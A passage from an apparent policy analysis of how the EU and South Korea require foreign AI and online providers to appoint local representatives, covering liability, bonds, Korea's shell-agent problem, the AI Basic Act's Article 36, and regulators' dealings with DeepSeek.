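The system is too new to judge. Member states had until 18 February 2026 to pass the necessary laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/1544* (2023), and the Luxembourg government (2026) did not file its bill until March. Existing providers had until 18 August to name a representative. The directive covers messaging services, domain registries and services that store users' data, so it would probably reach a cloud company that stores customers' files and runs AI models on them. It is unclear whether it covers a chatbot whose users communicate only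 with the provider. That depends on whether storing their data is a defining part of the service.

This looks like the best model for an AI law, because a representative can easily tell whether a request has gone unanswered and can usually do something about it. An AI law could likewise make the representative jointly liable for late, missing or incomplete replies, while leaving the fine for an unsafe model with the provider. It could also copy the early check on the representative's powers and resources, which the AI Act lacks.

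### Defective products

Since May 2021, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has let people harmed by a defective device claim full compensation from the authorised representative of a manufacturer outside the Union, if the manufacturer neglected its main duties. The manufacturer can't delegate many of those duties to the representative, including designing the device safely and evaluating it clinically. The representative can therefore owe compensation for work that it isn't legally allowed to take over. The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring every representative to have a qualified person permanently available and to end the mandate if the manufacturer breaks the rules.

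The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will apply the same kind of liability to ordinary software. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December) and treats software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants can seek compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, without having to show that anyone was careless.

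When the manufacturer is outside the Union, the importer and the authorised representative are also liable. The directive defines an authorised representative as anyone in the Union with a written mandate from the manufacturer to carry out specified tasks. A representative appointed under the AI Act seems to fit this definition. Read literally, the definition might even cover a firm that represents a software company only for privacy law, though a court could well find that reading too broad.

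Suppose a foreign company's chatbot gives a user in Lyon a dangerous dose for a common medicine, and she ends up in hospital. She would probably find no importer, because she used the service directly online. She could sue the company's AI Act representative in Paris, who would be liable for the full amount if the court found the chatbot defective. Several provisions would help her:

- Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the representative to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. That could include the technical documentation that the AI Act makes it hold, subject to protection for trade secrets.
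- If the representative refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.
- The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused her injury, if the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that either is likely.
- A contract between the company and its representative cannot limit what she recovers.

The representative has defences, for example that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Proving this would require help from the provider's engineers, and the provider may have stopped responding to the representative.

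Article 8 also doesn't specify which representative is liable when one replaces another. A firm that takes over a mandate in 2029 can't tell from the text whether it is liable for a version released in 2027 under its predecessor.

### Evidence on fees and supply

Making representatives liable could mean that nobody accepts the role, or that only large providers can afford someone who does. Mishcon de Reya thought the EDPB's draft would have deterred many firms and led others to demand heavy indemnities, which are promises by the company to reimburse its representative. While the *Rondón* appeal was pending, Jenner & Block warned in *Further Clarity on Liability of Local Representatives Under the UK GDPR Expected* (2022) that naming a representative could become "less practical (and more expensive)". In *Authorised representatives* (2025), Vermeulen, who co-founded a firm that provides representatives,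 calls the Product Liability Directive a "potential existential threat" to them. He doubts that an indemnity from a manufacturer in Asia would be worth much.

These are predictions, and several come from people with something to sell. There seem to be no published figures on how many representatives left the market or how much fees rose after any of these laws. For more than five years, foreign makers of medical devices have needed jointly liable representatives, and foreign devices are still on sale, so the market can evidently survive some liability. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the device rules, reports high and often disproportionate compliance costs, but it links them to complex regulation and slow certification, so they are little guide to representatives' fees.

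A regulator could study the effect of the Product Liability Directive by asking commercial representatives what they charge and whom they turn away, then asking again two years later. Software companies that use a representative only for tasks outside the directive would make a rough comparison group.

### When a representative can act as a gatekeeper

In legal theory, a gatekeeper is someone who can stop another person's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who won't sign false accounts. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should make gatekeepers liable for wrongs they fail to prevent. He looked for serious misconduct that ordinary penalties don't deter and gatekeepers who have too little reason of their own to intervene. The gatekeepers must also be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost and prevent it reliably,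 even if the wrongdoer would rather use someone else.

Foreign AI providers fit the first part of this description. A fine does little to deter a company that nobody can force to pay, and a commercial representative that objects to a client's conduct may lose the client.

Preventing a breach is harder, because a representative can't switch off a model running on servers in another country. It can resign, but resigning matters only if the provider needs a representative to stay in business and can't find a less careful one. Foreign trademark applicants easily found American lawyers who would lend their names for about $35 an application.

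A representative can notice some breaches at little cost, such as a missing safety evaluation, an unanswered letter from a regulator, or the provider's failure to publish its summary of training data. It would struggle to discover that engineers had tested a version of the model that was more likely to pass than the one they released. Hiring experts to repeat the tests could cost many times the representative's annual fee, and the experts would need access that the provider might refuse.

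So the theory supports liability for unanswered requests and obvious gaps in the file, but gives much less support to liability for every unsafe model. A provider's own subsidiary could be different if it employs engineers or controls local sales, because it may be able to see the fault and stop selling the product. Importers of physical goods can also stop sales, by keeping the goods in the warehouse.

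Liability might still help when a representative cannot detect breaches. A representative that must pay for a provider's breaches has a reason to charge risky providers more, as an insurer does, and the higher fee gives those providers a reason to be careful. This works only if the representative can tell risky providers from safe ones and has enough money to worry about losing it.

### A €60 million fine and a €50,000 firm

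Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion and the law's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €60 million. Its representative is a small company with €50,000 in assets. Even if the law makes the representative liable for the whole fine, the regulator can recover less than 0.1% of it from that company.

Suppose the chance of a maximum fine is 1% a year. The representative's expected annual loss is then 1% of the most it could lose, and it must add roughly that much to its fee to break even.

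| Representative's position | Most it can lose | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Liable in full, with ample assets | €60 million | €600,000 |
| Liable up to a €5 million cap, with ample assets | €5 million | €50,000 |
| Liable in full, with €50,000 in assets | €50,000 | €500 |

A representative with enough assets to pay the fine has to charge an extra €600,000 a year to cover the risk. A small company with €50,000 in assets can charge an extra €500, because a fine would bankrupt it and the rest of the debt would be uncollectable. Legal economists call such a defendant "judgment-proof". A provider choosing on price will hire the small company. Making representatives fully liable without requiring minimum assets would therefore favour the firms least able to pay.

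The small company can charge even less per client if it takes on more of them. If it represents 300 such providers, each with an independent 1% chance of the fine, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is fined within the year. The company still can't lose more than €50,000, so its expected loss is less than €160 per client. If it goes bankrupt, the other 299 providers lose their representative too.

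A €5 million cap reduces the expected loss to €50,000 a year, or 0.0025% of the provider's turnover, and a well-funded firm might accept that. The regulator could recover up to a twelfth of the fine from the representative and could still pursue the provider for the rest. But the small company can't pay €5 million either, so the law needs a separate rule to keep out firms without the money.

These figures are rough because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, nobody knows the true chance of a fine, and a cautious firm would charge more than its expected loss because one bad year could ruin it. Fines based on turnover make full liability much cheaper for small providers. With a turnover of €5 million, the 3% fine would be €150,000 and the expected loss €1,500 a year. Requiring that provider to find a representative worth €5 million would be excessive, so any minimum should rise with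 the size of the possible fine.

### Insurance, bonds and caps

A law could require representatives to carry insurance, as Oregon's federal court does for outside lawyers. Insurance suits compensation claims, and an insurer has its own reasons to ask what the representative checks before signing. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to arrange financial cover proportionate to the device's risk and the company's size. Insurance is less useful for regulatory fines, because many legal systems forbid insuring against them or leave it unclear whether this is allowed. Policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, such as a provider lying to a regulator.

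A bond deals with fines more directly. The provider deposits money in the country, or has a bank there guarantee a fixed sum, and the regulator draws on it if a fine remains unpaid after any appeal. US customs makes importers post bonds to secure the duties they owe. If a bank charged 1% a year for a €5 million guarantee, the provider would pay €50,000, the same as the expected cost of the capped liability. The regulator would know the money existed, and the representative's assets would no longer matter for the part of the fine the bond covers.

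Bonds favour large companies, because banks charge financially weak ones more for a guarantee or refuse them altogether. Trading partners may also see bonds as a trade barrier, and a provider that won't name a representative won't post a bond either. Lawmakers could limit these problems by basing the amount on the provider's revenue in the country and exempting providers below a threshold, such as a hobbyist who puts a model online for free.

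One advantage of joint liability over a bond is that a representative that has paid a fine can sue the provider for reimbursement under their contract. Foreign courts rarely enforce another country's fines, but they're generally more willing to hear contract claims. The provider might object that the claim is an indirect way of enforcing the fine, and Vermeulen is right that suing across borders is slow and expensive. A sensible representative would therefore ask for a deposit before signing. This private deposit would serve much the same purpose as a public bond, except that the representative would set the amount.

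Liability can also discourage a representative from making the report that the AI Act requires when it resigns over a provider's breach. A representative that could owe €5 million because of its report would have a strong reason to stay quiet or avoid looking for breaches. A drafter who wants both liability and disclosure could reduce or cancel the share owed by a representative that reports promptly and hands over its evidence. Competition authorities make a similar offer to cartel members who confess first.

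The rule should also set an end to the representative's liability. Indefinite liability would lead representatives to charge for decades of risk, but if they could end it by resigning, they would leave at the first sign of trouble. One workable compromise is to hold the representative liable only for requests that arrived during its term. The provider's bond should last longer, until the regulator's time limit for bringing a case has passed. Otherwise, a provider could withdraw its chatbot and recover its deposit within days.

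## How Korea tried to stop foreign firms naming empty offices

A law can also control whom a foreign company names as its representative, instead of how much that representative must pay. South Korea at first let companies choose anyone, and several of the largest companies chose firms that seem to have existed only to serve as their representatives. It then tightened the rule one law at a time over several years. Its new AI law again leaves the choice to the companies.

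### Nine companies at one address

Korea created its domestic agent system in September 2018 to make foreign online services more responsible to their Korean users. As Asia Business Daily's *Changed to a Paper Company Korean Corporation... But a Half-Baked Domestic Agent* sets out the rules, a service with no address or office in Korea had to name an agent if any one of these applied:

- its total sales in the previous year reached 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million);
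- its sales from information and communication services reached 10 billion won;
- it held personal information on an average of at least a million daily users in the last three months of the year;
- the authorities had asked it for documents over a suspected breach.

A company could be fined up to 20 million won (about $15,000) for naming no representative, but it faced no penalty for naming a shell company, because the ministries did not regard that as a problem.

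Kang's *Youngsik Kim Proposes 'Google Proxy Law'* reports that by 2021 the domestic agents of nine companies, including Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, shared an address. The lawmaker Kim Young-sik had obtained the data from the three authorities that ran the system. In the company registry, the agents had similar structures and founding dates, and each listed its purpose as serving as a domestic agent.

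A shared address doesn't prove neglect, since one professional firm could serve nine clients well. Events in 2022 are better evidence. On 28 July, seven civic groups took a letter about Meta's privacy policy to its agent's office in central Seoul and found it closed, according to Lee's *The Task Left by Meta and Google Controversy*. The office might have been closed only that day. But Meta's agent also took no part in an investigation by Korea's privacy regulator into how online services collected personal data, and a law firm answered the regulator's questions instead.

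The agents may well have been doing all that the law required. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, points out that Korea's privacy and telecoms laws required agents only to pass messages between the company, its users and the government, not to resolve complaints. The people who could answer the authorities' questions therefore remained abroad, even though the company had an address in Seoul.

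### Making the subsidiary the agent

Kim wanted to make a foreign company name its existing Korean subsidiary, such as Google Korea or Apple Korea, as its agent. He warned that a company set up only to be an agent could "slip away like a loach" after breaking Korean law. A working subsidiary has staff, an office and a business to protect, so it can't disappear as easily.

Parliament first limited the choice of representative through an amendment to the Telecommunications Business Act that took effect in May 2023. A foreign company with a presence in Korea had to name either a Korean company that its headquarters had established or one whose executives and business it controlled.

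Google replaced its outside agent, Transcosmos Korea, with Google Korea. Meta set up a new company, Meta Communication Agent, which met the rule's wording because headquarters had established it. In Asia Business Daily's *Google and Meta Replace Domestic Representatives with Korean Corporations*, a Meta official said that Meta Korea supports advertising sales and has no role in the agent's duties. That may be accurate, but the new company was still close to what Kim had warned about. The ministry in charge said it would penalise an agent that failed in its duties but would not check whether an agent was a shell. A drafter could prevent this by requiring foreign firms to name their subsidiary with the most employees in the country.

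The amendment also left the privacy and network laws unchanged. Under those laws, Google kept a company called The Agent as its agent, and Meta kept Privacy Agent Korea, which had the same address. Users with a complaint about their personal data, who probably had the most reason to contact an agent, still had to go to these firms. A country that wants representatives under several laws would do better to use a single definition of who may serve, so that any correction applies to all of them.

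Since 2 October 2025, Korea's privacy law has also required a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to name that subsidiary as its agent. Headquarters must supervise the agent's work. The regulator can fine a company that breaks either rule.

A week earlier, the regulator had published the results of an inspection. According to MLex's *Google, Meta, OpenAI among 16 firms under South Korea privacy compliance push* (2025), the regulator found 16 companies that relied on law firms or separate entities and told them to switch to their Korean affiliates. The 16 included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zoom, Salesforce and Spotify. AliExpress, Temu, Airbnb, BYD and Oracle already complied.

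The 16 companies had until 2 April 2026. OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy on 1 April, and an official at the regulator confirmed to DigitalToday that the company had named a local representative under the revised law. Progress at the other 15 is harder to follow because companies only have to publish the representative's name in their privacy policies, not file it with the regulator, which checks by investigating. If the law had required filing, the regulator could have listed on 3 April the companies that missed the deadline, without an investigation.

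### What a subsidiary cannot decide

During the 2022 dispute over Meta's privacy policy, and an earlier one over Google's rules on in-app payments, the companies' Korean representatives all said they "have no authority" because headquarters makes every decision.

This is partly an excuse, since headquarters decides how much authority its subsidiary has, but it is often true. If a Korean regulator asked a foreign developer's sales office in Seoul why a chatbot had given dangerous medical advice, the staff would have to ask the engineers abroad, just as a shell company would. But the sales office has employees whom officials can summon and who would find it awkward to ignore repeated letters.

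Under Korea's new duty of supervision, a parent company that leaves its subsidiary uninformed can no longer blame the subsidiary alone for failing to answer. But the duty doesn't give the subsidiary any power over the product. A law could also require the parent to give its representative powers and resources, as the Digital Services Act does, and to name an executive who will answer when the subsidiary can't.

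The subsidiary rule does not cover companies without a Korean subsidiary, as Lee noted in 2022. These companies can still name a law firm or a company that shares an office with eight others, and they usually have the least to lose in Korea. The rule also gives foreign companies a small reason not to open a Korean office, because they would then lose their free choice of agent, but in most cases the sales an office brings in will matter far more.

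For companies with no Korean address, the regulator planned in 2025 to publish guides and raise awareness, according to Asia Business Daily's *Google, Meta, OpenAI, etc. Required to Designate Korean Subsidiaries as Domestic Representatives*. Setting conditions on outside agents would probably do more. For instance, each agent could be required to declare how many clients and employees it has, and to show that someone at the foreign company has agreed to take its calls. The regulator could then spot an agent with nine clients and no employees when it filed the form, instead of years later when a lawmaker asked for the data.

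### Article 36 of the AI Basic Act

Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 36 requires some AI companies with no address or office in Korea to name a domestic agent in writing and report the choice to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The requirement covers both developers and companies that offer services built on someone else's AI, so it is broader than the EU's rules for providers.

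The thresholds resemble those in the privacy law, with AI revenue added, as Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* explains. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives the final list. Any one of the following is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year;
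- an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year;
- a fine for disobeying the ministry's order to correct a breach or suspend a service.

The last of these can bring in smaller companies, but it comes too late. The ministry must first investigate a foreign company, deliver an order to it abroad and fine it for disobeying, all without a local agent. A company that has ignored an order and a fine is unlikely to obey a demand to appoint an agent. Korea's older agent rules had a better trigger, because a request for documents over a suspected breach was enough to require an agent.

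The agent has three tasks, according to the legal publisher Chambers:

1. It submits the results of the safety measures that the Act requires for AI systems above a threshold of computing power used in training.
2. It applies to the ministry for confirmation of whether a system counts as "high-impact".
3. It supports the safety and trustworthiness measures that high-impact AI requires.

High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, such as medical devices, hiring and loans.

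These tasks now give most agents little to do. The computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, expected only a few American models to exceed it. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, also reports the ministry's view that few current uses besides highly automated self-driving cars count as high-impact. The agent's tasks don't include the duties most relevant to an ordinary chatbot, which are to tell users that they are dealing with AI and to label what it produces.

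It is also unclear which government questions the agent must answer. The law firm Cooley describes an agent legally responsible for responding to government inquiries, but the three tasks don't include a general duty to respond. An agent for a popular chatbot could reasonably argue that a question about labelling is outside its role. The Act would be stronger if it required the agent to answer any question about the company's compliance.

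Korea's Act is clearer than the EU's about who is responsible when an agent breaks the rules. Article 36(3) treats an agent's breach as a breach by the company that appointed it. If a Seoul law firm acting as agent files a safety report that leaves out a serious test failure, the developer can't avoid responsibility by blaming the firm, as it might try to do under the EU AI Act. The clause does not make the agent liable for the developer's breaches, so a careless agent may risk little more than losing its client.

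### A small fine, not yet in use

The maximum fine for failing to name an agent is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003% of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% would be a thousand times as much. A competent agent with access to the company's engineers could easily cost more per year than the fine, so a company that considered only the money might prefer to pay the fine.

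The ministry can also order a company to correct a breach or suspend a service, but perhaps not over a missing agent. BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령(안)* (2025), a software trade group's comments on the draft decree, lists the breaches that the ministry may investigate. They concern labelling, safety and high-impact AI, but not the agent requirement in Article 36. If an order has to follow such an investigation, the ministry could fine a chatbot company for having no agent but couldn't suspend the chatbot for that reason alone. European authorities can suspend a chatbot for that reason under the EU AI Act.

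The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. An official told Son that the grace period delays punishment but not the duties. A company above the thresholds with no agent is therefore already breaking the law, but it is unlikely to be fined before January 2027.

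### Which AI companies have named an agent

Article 36 doesn't repeat the subsidiary rule that Korea had put into its privacy law less than four months earlier.

| | Privacy law, from October 2025 | AI Basic Act, from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company with a Korean subsidiary | Must name the subsidiary | May name anyone with a Korean address |
| Company without one | May name anyone with a Korean address | May name anyone with a Korean address |
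| Headquarters must supervise the agent | Yes | No |
| How the authority learns the name | From the company's privacy policy or an investigation | The company reports it |

The reporting duty improves on the privacy law and on the EU's rule for general-purpose models, which have no such duty. The ministry can at least see which companies have appointed nobody. But a company can still have a real subsidiary as its agent for one law and a shell for another, as Google did in 2023.

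In spring 2026, Son found that Anthropic was the only foreign AI company to have reported an agent to the ministry. The company named its subsidiary, Anthropic Korea LLC, with a legal executive from its headquarters as the representative, and published the contact details. This seems better than a shell company or a local sales office because it combines a Korean address with someone who can presumably speak for the company. But Korean officials couldn't easily question an executive who works in the United States. Anthropic also reported its agent when it faced little risk of a fine, so its example doesn't show whether the law would make a reluctant company comply.

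OpenAI has promised to comply with Article 36. The ministry considers the company subject to the rule even though it has a Korean subsidiary, which suggests that a subsidiary doesn't count as the parent's own office in Korea. If it did, every foreign company with a Korean subsidiary would be exempt.

The ministry official said companies were still working out details such as how much authority an agent should have. They worried less about penalties than about how compliance with Korean law might affect their contracts and their position in international law. One plausible concern is that naming an agent could look like an admission that Korean law governs a service whose terms specify California law. A clause in the Act stating that an appointment does not count as a concession in private contract disputes would address much of that concern with little downside. The number of agents on file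 a few months after fines become possible will be a fairer measure of how well Article 36 works than the one company on file in spring.

### Does the rule discriminate?

Critics have attacked Article 36 both for burdening foreign companies and for sparing them. ITIF, a think tank, makes the first criticism in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). It argues that risky AI systems should face extra oversight wherever their makers are based, and it would replace the revenue and user thresholds with a test of whether a system is high-impact.

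Revenue is a poor measure of risk, but Article 36 doesn't hold foreign companies to higher safety standards, because the duties on labelling, safety and high-impact AI also apply to Korean ones. A Korean company already has an office, directors and property that the ministry can reach, and an agent gives the ministry a little of that access to a foreign company. ITIF's amendment would also leave nearly all foreign chatbots without an agent, because the ministry regards so few systems as high-impact.

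*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes the opposite criticism, that the thresholds shield all but the largest technology companies. That is true of the test based on total revenue, but the threshold for AI revenue is only $6.6 million, which many start-ups would exceed if worldwide sales count.

BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objects to counting worldwide sales. Meeting any one threshold is enough, so a large foreign company with a handful of Korean customers must name an agent. BSA would count only revenue from users in Korea. This seems fair, and it would tie the duty to the company's real connection with the country, but the ministry would have to rely on each company's own breakdown of its sales. Free services would also escape the duty unless they had a million daily users.

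BSA also asks that the agent be only a contact point, with no legal responsibility for the company's conduct. It fears that qualified firms would otherwise refuse the role. Article 36(3) already holds the company responsible for the agent's breaches, so confirming that the agent isn't liable for the company's own breaches would change little. Reducing the agent to a contact point would change more, because it would repeat Korea's earlier use of agents who only passed on messages.

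### The trade objection

American trade groups have a stronger argument against the subsidiary rule. Article 12.5 of the Korea-US free trade agreement bars either country from requiring a foreign service supplier to set up "a representative office or any form of enterprise" on its territory as a condition of supplying services from abroad. CCIA used this provision against a 2024 proposal to make foreign online retailers name their Korean subsidiaries as agents and have those subsidiaries handle customer disputes.

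CCIA's clearest example is a company that has a Korean office for some of its business but supplies other services entirely from abroad. Under the proposal, the office would have to take on work for services it has no part in. The same reasoning would apply to the subsidiary rule in the privacy law. CCIA accepts that a duty to name an agent is not a problem as long as companies can meet it flexibly, for instance through a law firm.

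Korea can reply that its rule doesn't require anyone to open an office and only assigns a task to a subsidiary that already exists. CCIA would answer that the subsidiary may have to hire people to do it. Korea could then invoke the exceptions that trade agreements usually allow for measures needed to enforce privacy or consumer law. It would probably have to show that no lighter rule would work, and its best evidence is that under the lighter rule it tried from 2018, nine agents were at a single address.

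The United States isn't in a strong position to object to local agent requirements in general, because it has one for foreign carmakers and the AI LEAD Act contains a similar clause.

Article 36 as it stands would probably satisfy CCIA, because a company can name a law firm. In its comments on the AI decree, CCIA (2025) doesn't object to the agent rule. It says the computing threshold is discriminatory, because it would cover American companies but miss capable Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3, which used less computing power. The treaty argument would come up again if Korea added the subsidiary rule to its AI law. Park reports that the Korean government has weighed American companies' views on the Act carefully, because of the alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and Korea's need for the companies' technology.

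Korea could reduce the risk of a dispute by letting a foreign AI company choose its agent at first and checking whether the agent does the work. If the agent missed a deadline or couldn't put the ministry in touch with someone who knew the answer, the company would have to name its subsidiary instead. Because this stricter rule would apply only to companies whose agents had failed, Korea could more easily defend it as necessary. The ministry would have to question agents regularly, even when nothing had gone wrong, or it would discover empty offices only when it urgently needed an answer.

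## Questioning providers through a representative, from DeepSeek to the first AI Act requests

In early 2025 Korea's privacy regulator applied its older, looser agent rule to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose newly released chatbot had spread worldwide within days. Regulators in Italy, Greece and Germany were looking into the same service. DeepSeek had no representative anywhere at first, then named one in Korea within weeks and one in the EU only after four months. Its conduct before and after each appointment is some of the best evidence available on what a representative changes.

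### Europe: a denial and a late appointment

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek's companies in Hangzhou and Beijing. It asked which personal data they collected and from where, for what purposes and on what legal basis, whether they kept the data in China, and whether they scraped the web for training data (Christakis and Raj 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*).

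DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that the app was gone from the stores, but that the website still worked in Italy and already registered users could still use the service. On 30 January it prohibited DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data and opened a formal investigation.

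A representative would probably have made little difference during those three days. The Garante's questions reached the company, which answered within a day that European law did not apply. The problem was that answer, and a firm in Milan acting on the company's instructions would have given the same one.

DeepSeek softened its position on 14 February, when it published a new privacy policy with a section for European users, which set out legal bases under the GDPR and disclosed that its servers were in China. It still had no representative in the Union. Luxembourg's regulator had warned on 3 February that the lack of one made it "difficult, if not impossible" for people to exercise their rights. The same month, German regulators opened a joint inquiry that checked, among other things, whether DeepSeek had a representative.

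The Greek regulator finally got DeepSeek to appoint a representative. Homo Digitalis, a civil society group, had asked the regulator on 30 January to investigate, and it opened a case on 6 February. On 21 May it ordered DeepSeek to name a representative. On 28 May DeepSeek reported that it had appointed Prighter, a commercial firm in Vienna, and the next day the regulator closed that part of its inquiry.

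Christakis and Raj conclude from this that Article 27 of the GDPR, which requires the representative, is a powerful enforcement lever. They argue that regulators may get faster results by enforcing duties when the breach is obvious and the remedy is specific. DeepSeek did obey within a week, but the Greek authority had taken three and a half months to issue the order. The order also required only that DeepSeek appoint a representative, which a company can do by hiring a commercial firm, without changing its product. Greece was not the only source of pressure either, because Berlin's regulator had made its own demands two weeks earlier.

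The Greek authority could have got more out of the appointment by keeping the case open, immediately sending its questions about the chatbot to the representative in Vienna, and seeing who answered and how well.

### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

On 6 May the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) gave DeepSeek three options: remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, said the company had not given her office "convincing evidence" that German users' data had equivalent protection in China. Her wording suggests that DeepSeek did send her office something.

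By then DeepSeek had had a representative for a month. Kamp did not mention Prighter when she announced her next step on 27 June, but she pointed out that the company had no establishment in the EU. Appointing Prighter had not moved the case to Austria. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in one member state deals chiefly with that state's regulator, but a representative doesn't count as an establishment. Regulators across the EU could therefore keep pursuing DeepSeek separately.

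Kamp next sent notices about the DeepSeek app to the Apple and Google companies in Ireland that run their European app stores, rather than to DeepSeek. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content, and the platform must then review the notice and decide what to do. Three other German state regulators supported the move. Christakis reports in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that both companies declined to remove the app, and it was still available in Germany in January 2026.

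The notices relied on a disputed legal theory. Berlin accused DeepSeek of breaking the GDPR's rules on transferring data abroad. Christakis points out that, under the EDPB's own guidelines, a foreign company does not make a "transfer" when it collects data directly from users in the Union, as DeepSeek's chatbot does. He accepts that DeepSeek must still meet the GDPR's other duties, including keeping data secure. Whatever Apple's and Google's actual reasons, the dispute gave them an easy ground for refusing. A regulator that wants an app store to act on a notice would do better to cite a breach the store can check for itself, such as DeepSeek's lack of a representative before 28 May.

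### Korea: an email and ten weeks of changes

DeepSeek entered the Korean market on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), Korea's privacy regulator, had no representative to write to, so it emailed the company at the end of the month. Its questions were similar to Italy's and covered where the data went, on what legal basis, and whether any left the country.

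DeepSeek, by contrast, admitted in its answer that it had not taken Korean legal requirements into account when it launched worldwide. On 15 February it withdrew its app from the Korean stores on the regulator's recommendation, but existing users kept their access. By late February it had named a local agent.

Changes to the service followed over the next two months:

- On 17 March DeepSeek let users opt out of having their prompts used for training.
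- On 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean, with the details that Korean law requires.
- On 10 April it stopped sending the text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company linked to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.
- During the inspection it also added an age check at sign-up and fixed several security flaws.

The PIPC also got real information. In its first privacy policy, DeepSeek claimed the right to collect users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms". It told investigators that it had written this before deciding what the service would collect, and that it had never gathered such data. Only people who knew the product could have given that answer, so the questions were reaching them, whether or not the agent helped.

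On 24 April the PIPC published its findings and recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already sent abroad, among other things. DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, which now bind it like orders. It had 60 days to report on its compliance, and the PIPC planned to inspect it at least twice a year. On 28 April, ten weeks after the withdrawal, Koreans could download the app again.

### Did the representative make the difference?

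| What the regulator asked for | Did DeepSeek have a local representative? | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, January: an explanation of its data use | No | Denied that the law applied |
| Korea, January: much the same explanation | No | Admitted it had neglected the law |
| Korea, February to April: specific fixes | Yes, by late February | Made them |
| Berlin, 6 May: leave the app stores, stop sending data to China, or prove it was protected there | Only from 28 May | Had not complied by 27 June |
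| Greece, 21 May: name a representative | No | Named one in a week |

The first two rows make the most useful comparison. The Italian and Korean regulators sent DeepSeek similar questions within days of each other, when it had no representative in either country. DeepSeek rejected Italy's authority and accepted Korea's, so its willingness to cooperate differed before any representative was in place.

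Christakis and Raj offer three explanations for the contrast between Europe and Korea: the PIPC's record of tough enforcement, Korea's stronger rules on who must answer for a foreign company, and the value of the Korean market to DeepSeek.

The timing rules out most of the explanation based on Korea's rules. That explanation relies on the subsidiary rule, which Korea added to its privacy law only in April 2025, after DeepSeek had appointed its agent, and which took effect in October. DeepSeek also seems to have had no Korean subsidiary to name. In February 2025 it could choose almost anyone, as it could in Europe.

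Korea's enforcement record is a better explanation, but Italy's was strong too. The PIPC had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data in a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay. The Garante had blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and, a month before it wrote to DeepSeek in January 2025, had fined OpenAI €15 million, which OpenAI appealed.

The market explanation fits the facts best. DeepSeek withdrew its app from stores in both Italy and Korea but worked to return only in Korea. Market size alone can't explain the difference, since Italy has more people than Korea. Perhaps Koreans took to the chatbot faster, or DeepSeek, with reportedly fewer than 200 employees, could deal properly with only one regulator at a time. Christakis and Raj also raise the shortage of staff, which is a more charitable explanation than a strategy of ignoring Europe.

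Another difference, not among their three explanations, is what each regulator wanted. A small team could make every change on Korea's list in a few weeks without moving any servers. Korea let the app return, and DeepSeek's policy for users worldwide still stated in December 2025 that it stored their data in China. Berlin asked DeepSeek to stop sending data to China or prove that the data was as safe there as in Europe. That would have meant building a separate service for Europeans or answering for how Chinese authorities use their powers, neither of which a representative could have arranged.

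The agent in Korea may still have helped. It gave the regulator someone to press for answers during two months of detailed exchanges, and may have saved time on translation and local procedure. But the evidence doesn't separate the agent's work from that of DeepSeek's own staff. In Europe, users gained a useful contact in Vienna for requests about their data. According to Christakis, DeepSeek's current policy also gives Europeans a right to opt out of training, though he doubts that regulators can easily check whether the company honours it.

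OpenAI's experience in Italy is a reason not to read too much into any of this. When the Garante blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI already had a representative in Europe, and it got the block lifted within weeks. But OpenAI also had Microsoft's money, plenty of lawyers and a strong wish to sell in Europe, so having a representative may not explain the quick result.

DeepSeek's position in Europe was much the same a year later. Italy's block was still in force in January 2026, and Christakis found that DeepSeek had taken no meaningful steps to address its storage of data in China.

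### The AI Office's first formal requests

By January 2025, the European Commission's AI Office was monitoring DeepSeek over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by criminals, according to *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* (Bertuzzi, 2025), which draws on an internal document. But the office's enforcement powers were still a year and a half away.

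It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. One group of questions went to some developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security:

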